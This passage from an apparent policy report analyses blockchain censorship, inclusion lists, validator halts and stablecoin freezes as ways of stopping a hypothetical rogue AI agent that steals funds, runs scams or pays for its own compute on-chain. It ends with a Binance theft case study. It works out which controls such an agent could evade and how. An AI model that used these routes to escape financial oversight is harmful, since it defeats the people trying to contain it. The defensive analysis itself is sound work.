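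Validators can also halt the whole chain. After the Neutron attack, validators on Cosmos Hub, a neighbouring chain, stopped producing blocks for more than 24 hours. The halt trapped 1.2 million ATOM, worth over $2.2 million, in the attacker's account, but it also stopped everyone else from using the chain. Another $1.8 million was already at the attacker's Ethereum address, where the halt had no effect.

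In the Sui, BNB Chain and Neutron cases, between 70% and just over 80% of the stolen money was still within reach when validators acted. Those attackers had just taken it all on one chain and had little time to move it. An agent that has traded on several chains for months would already have its money spread across them, so a ban on any one chain would probably catch a smaller share.

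## Refusal of transactions by validators and block builders

Ethereum has no chain-level blacklist, but its rules don't require anyone to include a particular transaction in a block. A company that produces blocks can therefore ignore an agent's transactions without anyone else on the network changing anything. If only some producers do this (partial censorship), the transaction waits until another producer includes it. Under full censorship, validators also reject other producers' blocks that contain the transaction, so it never enters the chain.

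### How an Ethereum block is made

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and randomly picks one validator to propose the block for each slot. Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, describe how that validator usually gets its block from a builder:

1. The agent's software sends a signed transaction to the public queue, or privately to a block builder so that other traders can't jump ahead of it.
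2. Builders take transactions from both sources and arrange them into the most profitable block they can. Each builder adds a payment to the proposer.
3. The builder sends the complete block to one or more relays. A relay checks the block and forwards only its header, a short summary, with the size of the payment.
4. The proposer signs the header that offers the most, without seeing the transactions. The relay then releases the full block.
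5. Other validators check the block and vote for it if it is valid.

Hiding the contents protects builders, because a proposer who saw a block before signing could copy its profitable trades.

Block builders can exclude a transaction most easily because they choose what goes into the block. They also run candidate transactions to see how much each one pays, so they can filter by what a transaction does as well as by who signed it. Ethereum's 2016 soft fork was abandoned because it would have made miners run transactions without being paid for them, but builders already do this as a normal part of their business.

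A relay can refuse any block that contains a transaction involving a blacklisted address. The builder can still send the block to another relay, but it will reach only the proposers who use that relay.

The proposer can't exclude individual transactions from a builder's block, but it decides which relays to use. It can also ignore all relays and build a block itself from the public queue, leaving out any transactions it likes. The remaining validators can only vote for or against the whole block, and the standard software votes for any valid block that arrives on time. Boss and Bodó (2025) conclude in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* that builders and relays have gained influence over which transactions get in, while validators have little influence except when it is their turn to propose a block.

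Relays will remain in use for some time. The Glamsterdam upgrade would build the separation between builders and proposers into Ethereum's protocol, but developers have so far scheduled it only for test networks, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

### Who produces the blocks

Validators had staked 43.8 million ether, nearly 36% of the supply, by the end of September 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026). The exchanges Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together hold around 30% of the staked ether, and Lido, a service that pools its users' ether, holds about 20%. Both figures come from Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), an interview with a Lido manager, who has an interest in making the exchanges look dominant. Some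 700 outside operators run Lido's validators, and 34 professional operators among them run about 88%.

Coinbase staked an average of 12.16% of all staked ether in the second quarter, according to its *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026* (2026). Bitmine, a listed company that buys ether as an investment, had staked 5.07 million ether by late September, or about 11.6% of the total. Bitmine (2026) reported 5.23 million in mid-November. Validators run by Figment, which stakes for institutions, held 6.26% in the second quarter (Figment, 2026). These shares can't simply be added up, because one company may own ether that another stakes.

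The builder market is much more concentrated. In a one-day snapshot from 2026, the relay-tracking site MEV Watch attributes 53.3% of the blocks that reached proposers through relays to a builder called Titan, 20.6% to Quasar and 10.7% to BuilderNet. In another snapshot, Rated's *PBS Landscape*, Titan has 50.6%, BuilderNet 29.9% and Quasar 15.5%. Second place evidently changes quickly, but Titan builds about half of the blocks in both snapshots. Greenfield Capital, which has invested in Titan's parent company, estimates that Titan takes 80% to 85% of the builders' combined surplus.

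Validators would lose little income by doing without builders. More than 96% of Ethereum's staking yield in the third quarter came from newly issued ether, and the rest came from tips and profits on the ordering of transactions. A validator that built all its own blocks would still keep some of the tips. Validators can therefore afford to censor transactions or to avoid builders that do.

### How long a refused transaction waits

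If a share c of blocks comes from producers who refuse the transaction, and each slot is an independent draw, the probability that the transaction is still waiting after n slots is cⁿ, because all n producers must have refused it.

The average wait, W, follows from a short argument. The transaction always needs at least one slot. With probability c that slot's producer refuses it, and the transaction is back where it started:

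W = 1 + cW, so W = 1 / (1 − c) slots

| Share of blocks that refuse | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after 10 minutes | Chance of still waiting after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | Practically none | Practically none |
| 80% | 1 minute | 0.001% | Practically none |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 0.5% | Practically none |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 61% | Practically none |
| 99.99% | 33 hours | 99.5% | 49% |

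Producers that refuse a transaction must produce about 99.99% of blocks to have an even chance of keeping it out for a whole day, which has 7,200 slots. If they produce half of the blocks, they add only one slot to its average wait.

According to MEV Watch's snapshot, builders supplied 6,468 blocks that day. If Titan alone had refused an agent's transactions, c would have been about 48% and the average wait 23 seconds. In about 730 slots, a tenth of the total, no builder's block went through a relay. In most of those slots, validators presumably built their own blocks, though in some nobody produced one. If every builder had refused the agent's transactions but those validators had not, the average wait would have been about two minutes or somewhat longer.

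The formula assumes that the transaction pays a sufficient fee and that every producer can see it. An agent that sends a transaction privately to a single builder depends entirely on that builder to include it. If the builder refuses, no other producer can include the transaction, because none of them knows it exists.

### What the Tornado Cash sanctions did to Ethereum's blocks

OFAC's sanctions on Tornado Cash, announced on 8 August 2022, let researchers measure refusals on a large scale. Ten days later, Ethereum's developers discussed censorship in a call, as the network was about to switch to proof of stake. One of them, Mamy André-Ratsimbazafy, expected censorship to fail because relays that accept all transactions should pay validators the most. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said that filtering relays would at worst delay the affected transactions, according to Blockworks' *Is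 Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*.

In the day to 14 October, a month after the switch, more than 51% of blocks came through relays that filtered out Tornado Cash transactions (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored*). The share reached 80% in November.

Gnosis co-founder Martin Köppelmann publicly reminded Flashbots, which ran the leading relay, that it had promised to act if censorship got worse. CoinDesk (2022) reported that Matt Cutler, who ran the rival relay company Blocknative, wouldn't say explicitly whether its relay would censor, but said it would filter addresses on OFAC's list.

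*Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) confirmed the delay Buterin described. It compared when Tornado Cash transactions appeared in the public queue with when they entered a block. The average wait rose from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November, an increase of 85%. The paper attributed 46% of Ethereum's blocks to producers who intended to comply with the sanctions.

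The delay formula gives a similar answer. An extra 13.5 seconds is about 1.1 slots, the delay expected if 53% of blocks refused. The comparison is imperfect because the switch to proof of stake also changed the timing of blocks between the two months. But if 80% of blocks had refused in November, the extra wait would have been about 48 seconds. The share of blocks that came through filtering relays therefore seems to have overstated the amount of censorship.

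Heimbach and colleagues collected all 1.4 million blocks from 15 September 2022 to 31 March 2023, along with data from 11 relays, and looked for transfers to or from 134 sanctioned addresses. Such transactions were twice as likely to appear in a block that a validator had built alone as in one from a builder. Supporters of separating builders from proposers had hoped that the design would prevent censorship, which this result calls into question.

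Heimbach and colleagues also found sanctioned transactions in blocks from relays that had promised to exclude them. Some relays updated their filters about two days after OFAC had added new addresses, which is long enough for an agent that can transfer funds in seconds to move its money.

*How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counts how many blocks from each of the ten largest proposers contained Tornado Cash transactions between January 2020 and December 2023. These proposers accounted for over half of all blocks, and their monthly counts ranged from zero to more than 700. Each proposer behaved much the same throughout, while builders changed their behaviour as the law developed. The two largest proposers, with about 40% of blocks between them, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions.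 From August 2023, nearly all of those blocks came from the builder Titan.

Blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees than blocks without them. The economists infer that the large proposers weren't accepting these blocks for the money, and that they value censorship resistance for its own sake. The data don't establish the first inference, because the blockchain records only winning bids. A proposer who always took the highest bid, without considering Tornado Cash, could have produced the same pattern. The result is better evidence against André-Ratsimbazafy's hope that listed transactions would carry high enough fees to get past a filter.

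The share of blocks from compliant relays nevertheless fell to 27% by May 2023, when over 60% of validators were using relays that didn't filter, such as Ultra Sound and Agnostic, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023). Switching was easy because a validator only has to edit a list of relays.

### How much filtering remains in 2026

The US Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, but some relays still filter other listed addresses. In MEV Watch's snapshot, two filtering relays made 16.4% of all block deliveries to proposers. BloXroute's "Regulated" relay made 15.2%, while the share of Flashbots, which led the market in 2022, had fallen to 1.2%.

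That 16.4% is a share of relay deliveries, not of blocks, so it is not the c in the delay formula. Several relays often deliver the same block, and MEV Watch counts each delivery separately, which gives 18,288 deliveries for only 6,468 blocks. MEV Watch argues in its methodology that the double counting cancels out, but this is true only if blocks from filtering relays have as many deliveries as the rest.

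By raw count, the bloXroute relay delivered 2,776 blocks, or 43% of the total, which is far more than 16.4%. But Ultra Sound, which doesn't filter, delivered 5,987, or about 93%, so at most 7% of the blocks can have come only through filtering relays. In the other 93%, the proposer was connected to a relay that would have accepted a listed transaction. If relays were the only obstacle, a listed agent would wait about 13 seconds on average instead of 12.

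Builders' behavior is more uncertain. A builder that leaves out listed transactions can offer its blocks to every relay, including the filtering ones. MEV Watch doesn't detect this, because it classifies relays by hand from their public statements and doesn't classify builders or examine the contents of blocks. Titan was willing to include Tornado Cash transactions in 2023, but the Fed's economists found that builders change their policies when the law changes. If Titan, Quasar and BuilderNet all began to refuse an address's transactions, c would be about 76% on MEV Watch's figures and 96% on Rated's, and the average wait would be between 50 seconds and five minutes.

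Validators can also choose to filter. Coinbase connects its validators to seven relays and offers OFAC screening as an option.

### BNB Chain's two builders

BNB Chain also separates builders from proposers, but only approved builders may take part. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MEV in Binance Builder*, traced blocks and trades there from April 2025 to February 2026. Two builders, 48Club and Blockrazor, made 46.6% and 41.3% of the blocks. There are no relays, so builders deal directly with 40 to 45 validators, who see the full list of transactions before they sign. Validators built less than 0.02% of blocks themselves.

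If both large builders refused an agent's transactions, c would be 87.8% and the average wait would be about eight blocks. That is more than a minute and a half on Ethereum but only about six seconds on BNB Chain, if its blocks are roughly three quarters of a second apart. Wang and colleagues give a block time of three seconds, but the block numbers they list span about 29.7 million blocks between late May and 10 February, which implies the shorter interval.

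Partial censorship by builders would be a weaker tool on BNB Chain than the concentration suggests. Wang and colleagues describe the chain as structurally more vulnerable to censorship than Ethereum. They infer this from trading profits and market share, and the inference is sensible. With so few builders and validators, only a small number of parties would have to agree to turn partial censorship into a complete ban, and BNB Chain's validators agreed on a blacklist within hours in October 2022. A proposer on BNB Chain can also read a block before signing it and refuse one that contains an agent's transaction, which a proposer on Ethereum can't do with a builder's block.

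### When validators reject each other's blocks

In 2022, validators that filtered their own blocks would still vote for other validators' blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. As long as validators do this, a transaction involving a blacklisted address eventually gets into a block. Full censorship begins when validators with more than half of the stake vote against blocks that contain such transactions.

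Suppose validators with 60% of the stake refuse to vote for any block containing the agent's transactions, and a validator outside the group proposes one. The censors vote for the previous block instead, and the next proposer from their group builds on it. Ethereum's software follows the branch with the most votes, so the new block drops out of the chain and its proposer loses the reward and the fees. After this had happened a few times, validators with no opinion about the agent would probably start leaving its transactions out too, to avoid the loss.

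Ethereum has a second threshold because of finality. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it, which normally takes about 13 minutes. Nobody can then replace the block without sacrificing at least a third of all staked ether or persuading users to change the rules.

| Stake that rejects blocks with the transaction | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than half | The transaction is late, but other validators' blocks survive |
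| More than half | Blocks with the transaction drop out of the chain; a dissenting third can still stop the chain from becoming final |
| Two thirds or more | The censors can make their version of the chain final without anyone's help |

Dissenters with more than a third of the stake can refuse to vote for the censored chain, which stops it from becoming final. Exchanges that wait for finality before crediting a deposit would notice within the hour. The protocol treats the dissenters as absent, just as it treats validators whose computers have failed, and shrinks their deposits until the remaining validators hold two thirds of the stake. If 40% of the stake dissents, the penalty formula gives everyone else about two weeks to decide what to do, and the dissenters lose about a quarter of their deposits.

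Users could respond with a fork, installing software that ignores the censors' chain and follows the dissenters' one. The censors' deposits would shrink on the new chain because they would not be participating in it, and the new software could also destroy those deposits. According to CryptoSlate's *Is Ethereum now under U.S. control?*, Buterin called in 2022 for penalising validators in this way if they censored at the protocol level.

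A fork like this would be as slow and messy as any other split. Somebody would also have to show that the censors ignored blocks because of their contents, since late blocks also get fewer votes. The threat probably works best if nobody has to carry it out. It would protect a widely used application better than a single AI agent that had stolen money, since few people would risk splitting Ethereum for the agent.

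Some operators said in 2022 that they wouldn't take part in full censorship. Lefteris Karapetsas, a software developer, publicly asked large staking companies whether they would censor at the protocol level if regulators told them to, or shut down their staking service. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, replied that he thought Coinbase would shut the service down, though he hoped never to face the choice. His reply was a social media post about a hypothetical and doesn't bind the company. It also doesn't rule out the milder kind of refusal, which Coinbase now offers its customers as a setting.

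On current figures, a censoring majority would need many participants. Coinbase, Kraken, Binance and Bitmine together hold at most 42% of the stake, so they would need Figment and some of Lido's operators, or others of similar size, to exceed half. Reaching two thirds would be much harder.

### What a delay does to an agent

The filters that relays use today contain addresses from OFAC's list, so they don't delay an AI agent unless OFAC has listed one of its addresses. If builders refuse an agent's transactions, the damage to the agent depends on how quickly those transactions lose their value.

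Partial censorship harms arbitrage most. An arbitrage trader buys a token where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive, and competing traders often close the price gap within a slot. If validators and builders exclude the agent's transactions from half of all blocks, it misses half of its opportunities, however short the average delay. An agent that makes $200 a day from arbitrage and pays $120 a day for computing would then make only $100 and lose $20 a day. Partial censorship could therefore slowly bankrupt an agent that funds itself through arbitrage, even at a level that would hardly affect other users.

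*Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) gives auction bids and stop-loss orders as two more examples of urgent transactions. A bid is worthless if it arrives after the auction closes. A stop-loss order, which sells an asset once its price falls to a set level, gets a worse price with each slot of delay if the market keeps falling.

A borrower has more time. Take the agent from the earlier example, which borrowed $1.2 million against 1,000 ether and stands to lose $30,000 if others liquidate half of the loan. Suppose ether is falling and the agent sends a repayment five minutes, or 25 slots, before the loan becomes unsafe:

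| Share of blocks that refuse | Chance that the repayment is too late | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically none | Practically none |
| 80% | 0.4% | About $110 |
| 90% | 7% | About $2,150 |
| 99% | 78% | About $23,300 |

If 80% of blocks exclude the agent's transactions, the delay poses little risk unless the price falls so suddenly that the agent has seconds rather than minutes to act. At 99%, it would have to act hours ahead to be safe.

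Most of the transactions an agent needs to keep running are even less urgent. It can pay next month's server bill twenty minutes late, and one delayed transaction is enough to move its funds to an address that isn't blacklisted yet. Delay also does little to protect an agent's victims. If the agent runs a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, builders can refuse deposits to it, as they once refused deposits to Tornado Cash, but a victim whose deposit arrives a minute late still loses the money.

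A short delay could be valuable when an issuer is about to freeze the agent's stablecoins. If Circle needs five minutes to get its freeze into a block, validators and builders have to keep the agent's USDC transfer out of blocks for that long, and the odds are the same as for the loan repayment. If the producers of 80% of blocks refuse the transfer, the chance of delaying it for five minutes is 0.4%. If the producers of 99% refuse it, the chance is 78%, but no group of builders can reach that share of Ethereum's blocks while a tenth of slots have no block from a builder.

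## Protocol rules that would force transactions into blocks

Builders can keep an agent's transaction waiting because Ethereum lets whoever makes a block leave out any transaction. An inclusion list would remove that choice for the pending transactions it contains, because the protocol would require the next block to include them. The most developed proposal for Ethereum is FOCIL, short for fork-choice enforced inclusion lists. The fork choice is the rule nodes use to decide which branch of the chain to follow, based on validators' votes. Developers had scheduled FOCIL for an upgrade expected in 2027, but its proposers withdrew it in December 2026.

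### How FOCIL works

Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7805*, specify a process that runs across two of Ethereum's 12-second slots:

1. In the first 8 seconds of a slot, 16 randomly chosen validators each publish a signed list of transactions from the public queue. A list can take up at most 8 KiB, which is enough for about 70 simple payments.
2. The other validators save the lists that reach them within 9 seconds and disregard any that come later.
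3. At about 11 seconds, whoever is building the next block adds the listed transactions it lacks.
4. The next slot begins, and its proposer publishes the block.
5. Four seconds later, the validators whose turn it is to vote compare the block with the lists they saved. If a listed transaction is missing without a valid excuse, they don't vote for the block.

FOCIL has validators vote against blocks that omit a required transaction. Such a block is still technically valid, but without votes it drops out of the chain. Full censorship would use the same voting mechanism to exclude blocks that contain a targeted transaction.

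A builder may leave out a listed transaction if the block has too little room left for it, or if the transaction would be invalid at the end of the block because the sender has already used its serial number or can no longer pay. If a committee member publishes two different lists, validators ignore both. Otherwise, a malicious member could send different lists to different validators and make an honest builder's block look incomplete to some of them.

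A builder could exploit the exception for full blocks by filling its blocks with its own transactions, but Ethereum raises its minimum fee by up to 12.5% after every full block and destroys the proceeds. After ten minutes of full blocks, the minimum fee would be about 360 times as high. That might price out the agent, along with nearly everybody else.

### Sixteen chances in every slot

If a share c of validators refuses to list the agent's transaction, the chance that none of k randomly drawn committee members lists it is cᵏ. In FOCIL, k is 16. If every builder omits the transaction unless a list forces it in, and every willing member lists it, the average wait is 1 / (1 − c¹⁶) slots.

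| Share that refuses | Chance that no member lists it in a given slot | Average wait with FOCIL | Average wait without FOCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8% | 12 seconds | 1 minute |
| 90% | 18.5% | 15 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 85.1% | 81 seconds | 20 minutes |

The last column uses the earlier delay formula, in which c is the share of blocks whose producers refuse the transaction. For an even chance of keeping a transaction out of blocks for a day, 99.9994% of validators would have to refuse it with FOCIL, compared with the producers of about 99.99% of blocks today.

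The benefit to a borrower could be large. In the earlier example of a loan repayment sent five minutes before the deadline, if 99% refused the transaction, forced inclusion would cut the chance of being too late from 78% to 1.8%, and the expected loss from $23,300 to about $540.

Under FOCIL, refusal by the largest builders would hardly matter, because validators write the lists. Even if every validator belonging to Coinbase, Kraken, Binance and Bitmine refused, the chance that a committee would consist entirely of their validators would be about one in a million.

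These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a member willing to list the transaction may still not do so. Thiery and colleagues leave the choice of transactions to the teams that write the node software, and suggest picking them at random, by fee or by waiting time. If 90% of validators refuse to list the transaction and the rest list it only half the time, the chance that nobody lists it rises from 18.5% to 44%, though the average wait is still only about 21 seconds.

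Committee members also receive no reward. Thiery and colleagues rely on altruism and argue that one honest member is enough. That seems reasonable if the software makes lists automatically, since an operator would then have to make a deliberate effort to filter them.

### What a place in the block doesn't guarantee

FOCIL doesn't control where in the block a transaction goes. A builder could include an agent's arbitrage trade, as the protocol requires, but put it behind a competitor's, so that the price gap has closed by the time the agent's trade runs. An agent that depends on arbitrage for income would therefore remain vulnerable to hostile builders.

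The lists also cover only transactions in the public queue, as The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026) explains. An agent that sends its trades privately to a builder would get no protection, so it would have to choose between secrecy and guaranteed inclusion.

Issuer freezes would still work under FOCIL. It checks only whether the transaction has the right serial number and the sender has enough ether, so a list could force a transfer of frozen USDC into the block, but the transfer would fail. A chain-level blacklist would also work if it made the agent's transactions invalid, because a list can't force an invalid transaction into a block.

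FOCIL works because validators vote according to the lists. If validators with more than half of the stake changed their software to ignore the lists, their votes would be enough to add blocks without the agent's transactions to the chain.

### Removing relays and hiding transactions

Two other proposals would change who can filter transactions. The first, enshrined proposer-builder separation, moves the auction between builders and proposers into Ethereum's protocol. The proposer commits to a builder's bid, the protocol guarantees the payment, and the builder then publishes the transactions, so proposers and builders no longer need a relay that both trust.

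Removing relays would eliminate one place to filter transactions but leave builders free to choose which ones to include. Wadhwa, Raghuveera and Khodarkovsky (2024), in *The Policy and Legal Implications of Inclusion Lists*, put censorship by relays at approximately 55% and censorship by builders at around 4% in the month to 8 October 2024. Removing relays might have made a real difference then, but it would matter much less now because so few blocks depend on filtering relays.

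Work on enshrined proposer-builder separation for the Glamsterdam upgrade has been slow. In April, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) described it as trickier to implement than expected.

The second proposal is to encrypt transactions while they wait to be included in a block. Under threshold encryption, each key holder in a group has one share of a secret. Once a block producer has committed to including the encrypted transactions in a set order, enough key holders release their shares for everyone to read the transactions. A group including Shutter Network and Gnosis sets out such a plan in *The Road Towards a Distributed Encrypted Mempool on Ethereum*.

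A builder could not tell that an encrypted transaction was a deposit into an agent's pyramid scheme. Depending on the design, it might still see who was paying the fee and could then filter by sender. It could also refuse all encrypted transactions, but it would lose the fees from honest users. Encryption would help an arbitrage agent more than FOCIL would, because competitors couldn't read its trades in advance.

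The proposals work best together. EtherWorld's *Hegotá Should Complete the Holy Trinity of Censorship Resistance* argues that transactions can be censored at several points on their way into a block, and that no single mechanism covers every point. With encryption and FOCIL, for example, a committee could force transactions into a block even though neither the committee nor the builder could read them.

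### From "must-ship" to withdrawn

FOCIL was at first a candidate for the Glamsterdam upgrade. In November 2025, developers leaned towards moving it to the next upgrade, Hegotá, if they could credibly commit to including it there, according to Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 7* (2025). They moved it on a call on 11 December, after what EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Consensus (ACDC) Call #171* describes as an intense debate about governance. According to Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 8* (2026), FOCIL is hard to combine with other big changes partly because it affects both the software that runs transactions and the software that handles votes.

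By April 2026, FOCIL was Hegotá's main feature. Developers planned its first dedicated test network for 31 August, still with 16 committee members, according to Ethereum's *focil-devnet-0 spec*. In September, the Ethereum Foundation rated 62 proposals for the upgrade and put only FOCIL and one other in the top, "must-ship" tier, which meant the schedule would adjust to them.

Its proposers withdrew it less than three months later, on 3 December. Julian Ma, who co-wrote the specification, confirmed this the next day in The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026). Ma said the aim was to free up people to work on post-quantum security, which protects against quantum computers that could forge the signatures that control addresses. Recent AI discoveries about cryptography had made that work seem more urgent.

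Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-written news report, says all six teams developing the software that runs transactions supported removing FOCIL from the fork. One developer called FOCIL too complex, and another thought it wasn't ready. Formal approval was still due on a call the following week.

Nobody in these reports rejects the idea of inclusion lists, so FOCIL could return in a later upgrade. But the commitment developers made when they first postponed it lasted less than a year, which is a good reason not to rely on any new date. Until a rule like this takes effect, the delays without FOCIL still apply.

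### Whether a validator could be liable

FOCIL's selection for Hegotá was controversial partly because critics thought it created new risks for validators, according to DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade*. One such risk is legal. If OFAC has put an agent's address on its sanctions list, a validator in the United States might be breaking the law by helping to get the agent's transaction into a block, even though the protocol requires it.

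Writing for the Proof of Stake Alliance, an industry group, Wadhwa and colleagues describe two ways regulators might react to EIP-7547. In this earlier design, a single proposer writes the inclusion list for the next block.

In the optimistic scenario, inclusion lists make Ethereum look more like the basic protocols of the internet, which carry data regardless of its content. Regulators conclude that pursuing validators and builders is pointless and focus on applications, which companies often control. In the pessimistic scenario, regulators notice that proposers choose which transactions to list, ask a proposer why it listed a sanctioned one, and use the answer as evidence against it.

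Wadhwa and colleagues don't say which scenario is more likely. All three have ties to Predicate, whose product lets developers set rules for transactions, so the company would benefit if regulation shifted towards applications. Their pessimistic scenario is still detailed and quite convincing.

They suggest that a cautious proposer could leave transactions involving sanctioned addresses off its list, or publish no list at all. Either option would probably protect the proposer but wouldn't help the agent's transaction. A proposer that wanted to resist censorship might have to move to another country. Committee members would have the same options under FOCIL, since they don't have to list any particular transaction.

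Builders would be in a worse position. Wadhwa and colleagues write that a builder would have no choice but to follow the list, and could be liable for a block that contained a sanctioned transaction. This slightly overstates the constraint, because a builder can decline to offer a block for that slot. But a builder that always declined would soon have no business if sanctioned addresses appeared on the lists often. Validators that build their own blocks would have the same problem, but only when it was their turn to propose.

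FOCIL would add a third group, the validators who vote on blocks. Even a validator that never listed a transaction or built a block would withhold its vote from a block because a sanctioned transaction was missing. It could argue that it was only running standard software. That argument is stronger for voters than for committee members, who could have filtered sanctioned transactions out of their lists.

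Hiding who wrote which list could protect committee members. In the *EIP-7805* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a supporter of FOCIL called the idea very promising but thought the design needed more research. Anonymous lists would make it harder to question members about their choices, but they would not protect builders, whose blocks would still contain the transaction.

### What adoption would mean for a government

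A government that wanted Ethereum to refuse an agent's transactions could today go to the few builders that make most blocks. Under FOCIL, it would have to reach far more people. Builders that obeyed its order would have to skip every slot in which an inclusion list contained one of the agent's transactions, and other builders or validators would make those blocks instead.

Orders to validators would achieve little more. Even if half of them refused to list the agent's transactions, a committee would consist entirely of refusers about once every nine days, which would usually delay the transactions by one slot. To keep the transactions out permanently, the government would need validators with more than half of the stake to ignore the lists when voting. Ethereum's users would see that as full censorship and might respond by splitting the chain.

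The government would lose less than this suggests, because refusing to include transactions is already a weak tool. It would mainly lose the chance to cause longer delays by pressuring a handful of builders.

It could still go to the agent's host, to the applications it uses through a company, or to the issuer of its stablecoins. FOCIL might even make freezes more reliable, because Circle's freeze is also a transaction and would have the same claim to a place in the next block. If the freeze and the agent's transfer were in the same block, a cooperative builder could put the freeze first. But to get that guarantee, Circle would have to send the freeze through the public queue, where the agent could see it before it took effect.

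## How the controls worked after the Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, in the largest theft in crypto's history. Two days later the FBI attributed the theft to a group of North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement. Some people speculated that AI agents were laundering the money, but the tracing company Elliptic saw no sign of an agent making decisions, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thinks people made the decisions and scripts did the repetitive work.

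The theft is still a useful test of these controls because the stolen money went through exchanges and lending protocols that an on-chain agent would also use. Within three days, stablecoin issuers, a lending protocol, a blockchain's emergency committee and the FBI had all tried to stop the money from moving.

### The first hour

Binance keeps part of its customers' money in hot wallets, which stay online so customers can withdraw at any time. TRM Labs concluded that the thieves had gained control of the system that signs transactions for these wallets. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack*.

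| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The first coins leave Binance: 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, in four minutes |
| 20:20 | The thieves take 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion, and 613 million USDT on Tron |
| 20:24 | They empty Binance's main Ethereum wallet |
| 20:38 | A security researcher warns Tether |
| About 21:05 | Tether and Circle have frozen about $1.8 billion |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a "potential security issue" |
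| 21:18 | Circle announces that it has frozen more than $800 million |
| 23:05 | A second wave of thefts hits Avalanche and Polygon |

Tether says it froze the money within 30 minutes of the incident. TRM Labs puts the freeze about 40 minutes after the main Ethereum transfer, according to The Straits Times' *Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders*, and by then an hour had passed since the first coins left. Tether's figure fits if it is counted from 20:38, when Taylor Monahan of the non-profit security group SEAL contacted the company.

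Both issuers acted before Binance had publicly confirmed anything. The tracing company Chainalysis got an automated alert within the first hour, but the transfers could have been Binance moving money between its own wallets. Chainalysis analyst Tom McLouth recalled in The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) that people had to decide whether to label the money as suspected stolen funds.

Circle acted surprisingly quickly, given its policy of waiting for a legal order. Its chief executive announced a freeze 54 minutes after the main Ethereum transfer, while still calling the event a "potential exploit". A court order could hardly have arrived by then, so Circle probably used the discretion its terms give it.

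Even so, the thieves converted much of the stolen value into assets without an issuer before the freezes took effect. They lost money by trading in a hurry. One trading firm that sold to them estimates that they paid over 15% more for ether than it cost elsewhere, and Bitquery puts their total loss from bad trades at about $119 million. That is less than 2% of what they stole, and it went to traders rather than to Binance.

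### What share of each asset was within reach

Binance put its loss at about $6.3 billion. TRM Labs counted $6.36 billion on ten blockchains and Elliptic counted $6.43 billion on eleven, so the three estimates differ by about 2%.

Estimates of the frozen total vary more. Binance's early figure was about $3 billion. TRM Labs found roughly $2.7 billion, including $2.67 billion in stablecoins, according to Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. The Block reported that Elliptic had verified $2.85 billion as frozen or seized, 94% of it in stablecoins. That is about $2.68 billion in stablecoins, so the difference between the two tracing companies' totals is almost entirely in other assets. Elliptic's total seems the best to use because it is more recent than TRM's and because Elliptic, unlike Binance, has no losses to play down.

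About half of the stolen assets were stablecoins, according to Financial Express' *Binance hack*. Combining that with Elliptic's figures gives a rough share for each type of asset:

| Asset | Stolen | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | About $3.2 billion | $2.68 billion | About 83% |
| Everything else | About $3.2 billion | $0.17 billion | About 5% |
| *of which bitcoin* | $1.47 billion | None | 0% |
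| *of which XRP* | $296 million | None | 0% |
| *of which SOL, Solana's coin* | About $96 million | None | 0% |
| Total | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | 44% |

The 83% could be several points off because "about half" is imprecise, but the gap between the first two rows is much larger than that error.

Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion, Circle more than $800 million, Ripple around $200 million and World Liberty Financial (the company behind USD1) about $27 million. Ripple, best known for its ties to XRP, could freeze only its own stablecoin, so the thieves kept all the XRP.

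The thieves' choice of blockchain also affected how much was frozen. Tether froze 379 million of the 613 million USDT they took on Tron, or about 62%, well below the overall share of stablecoins frozen.

In February 2025 the same group stole about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, nearly all of it in ether. Two months later only 3.84% of the money was frozen, according to MPost's *Bybit Reports Majority Of $1.4B In Stolen Funds Remain Traceable* (2025). That is close to the 5% frozen for assets other than stablecoins in the Binance case. The defenders may have become faster and better organised since the Bybit theft, but almost all of the improvement from 4% to 44% came from the difference in which assets were stolen.

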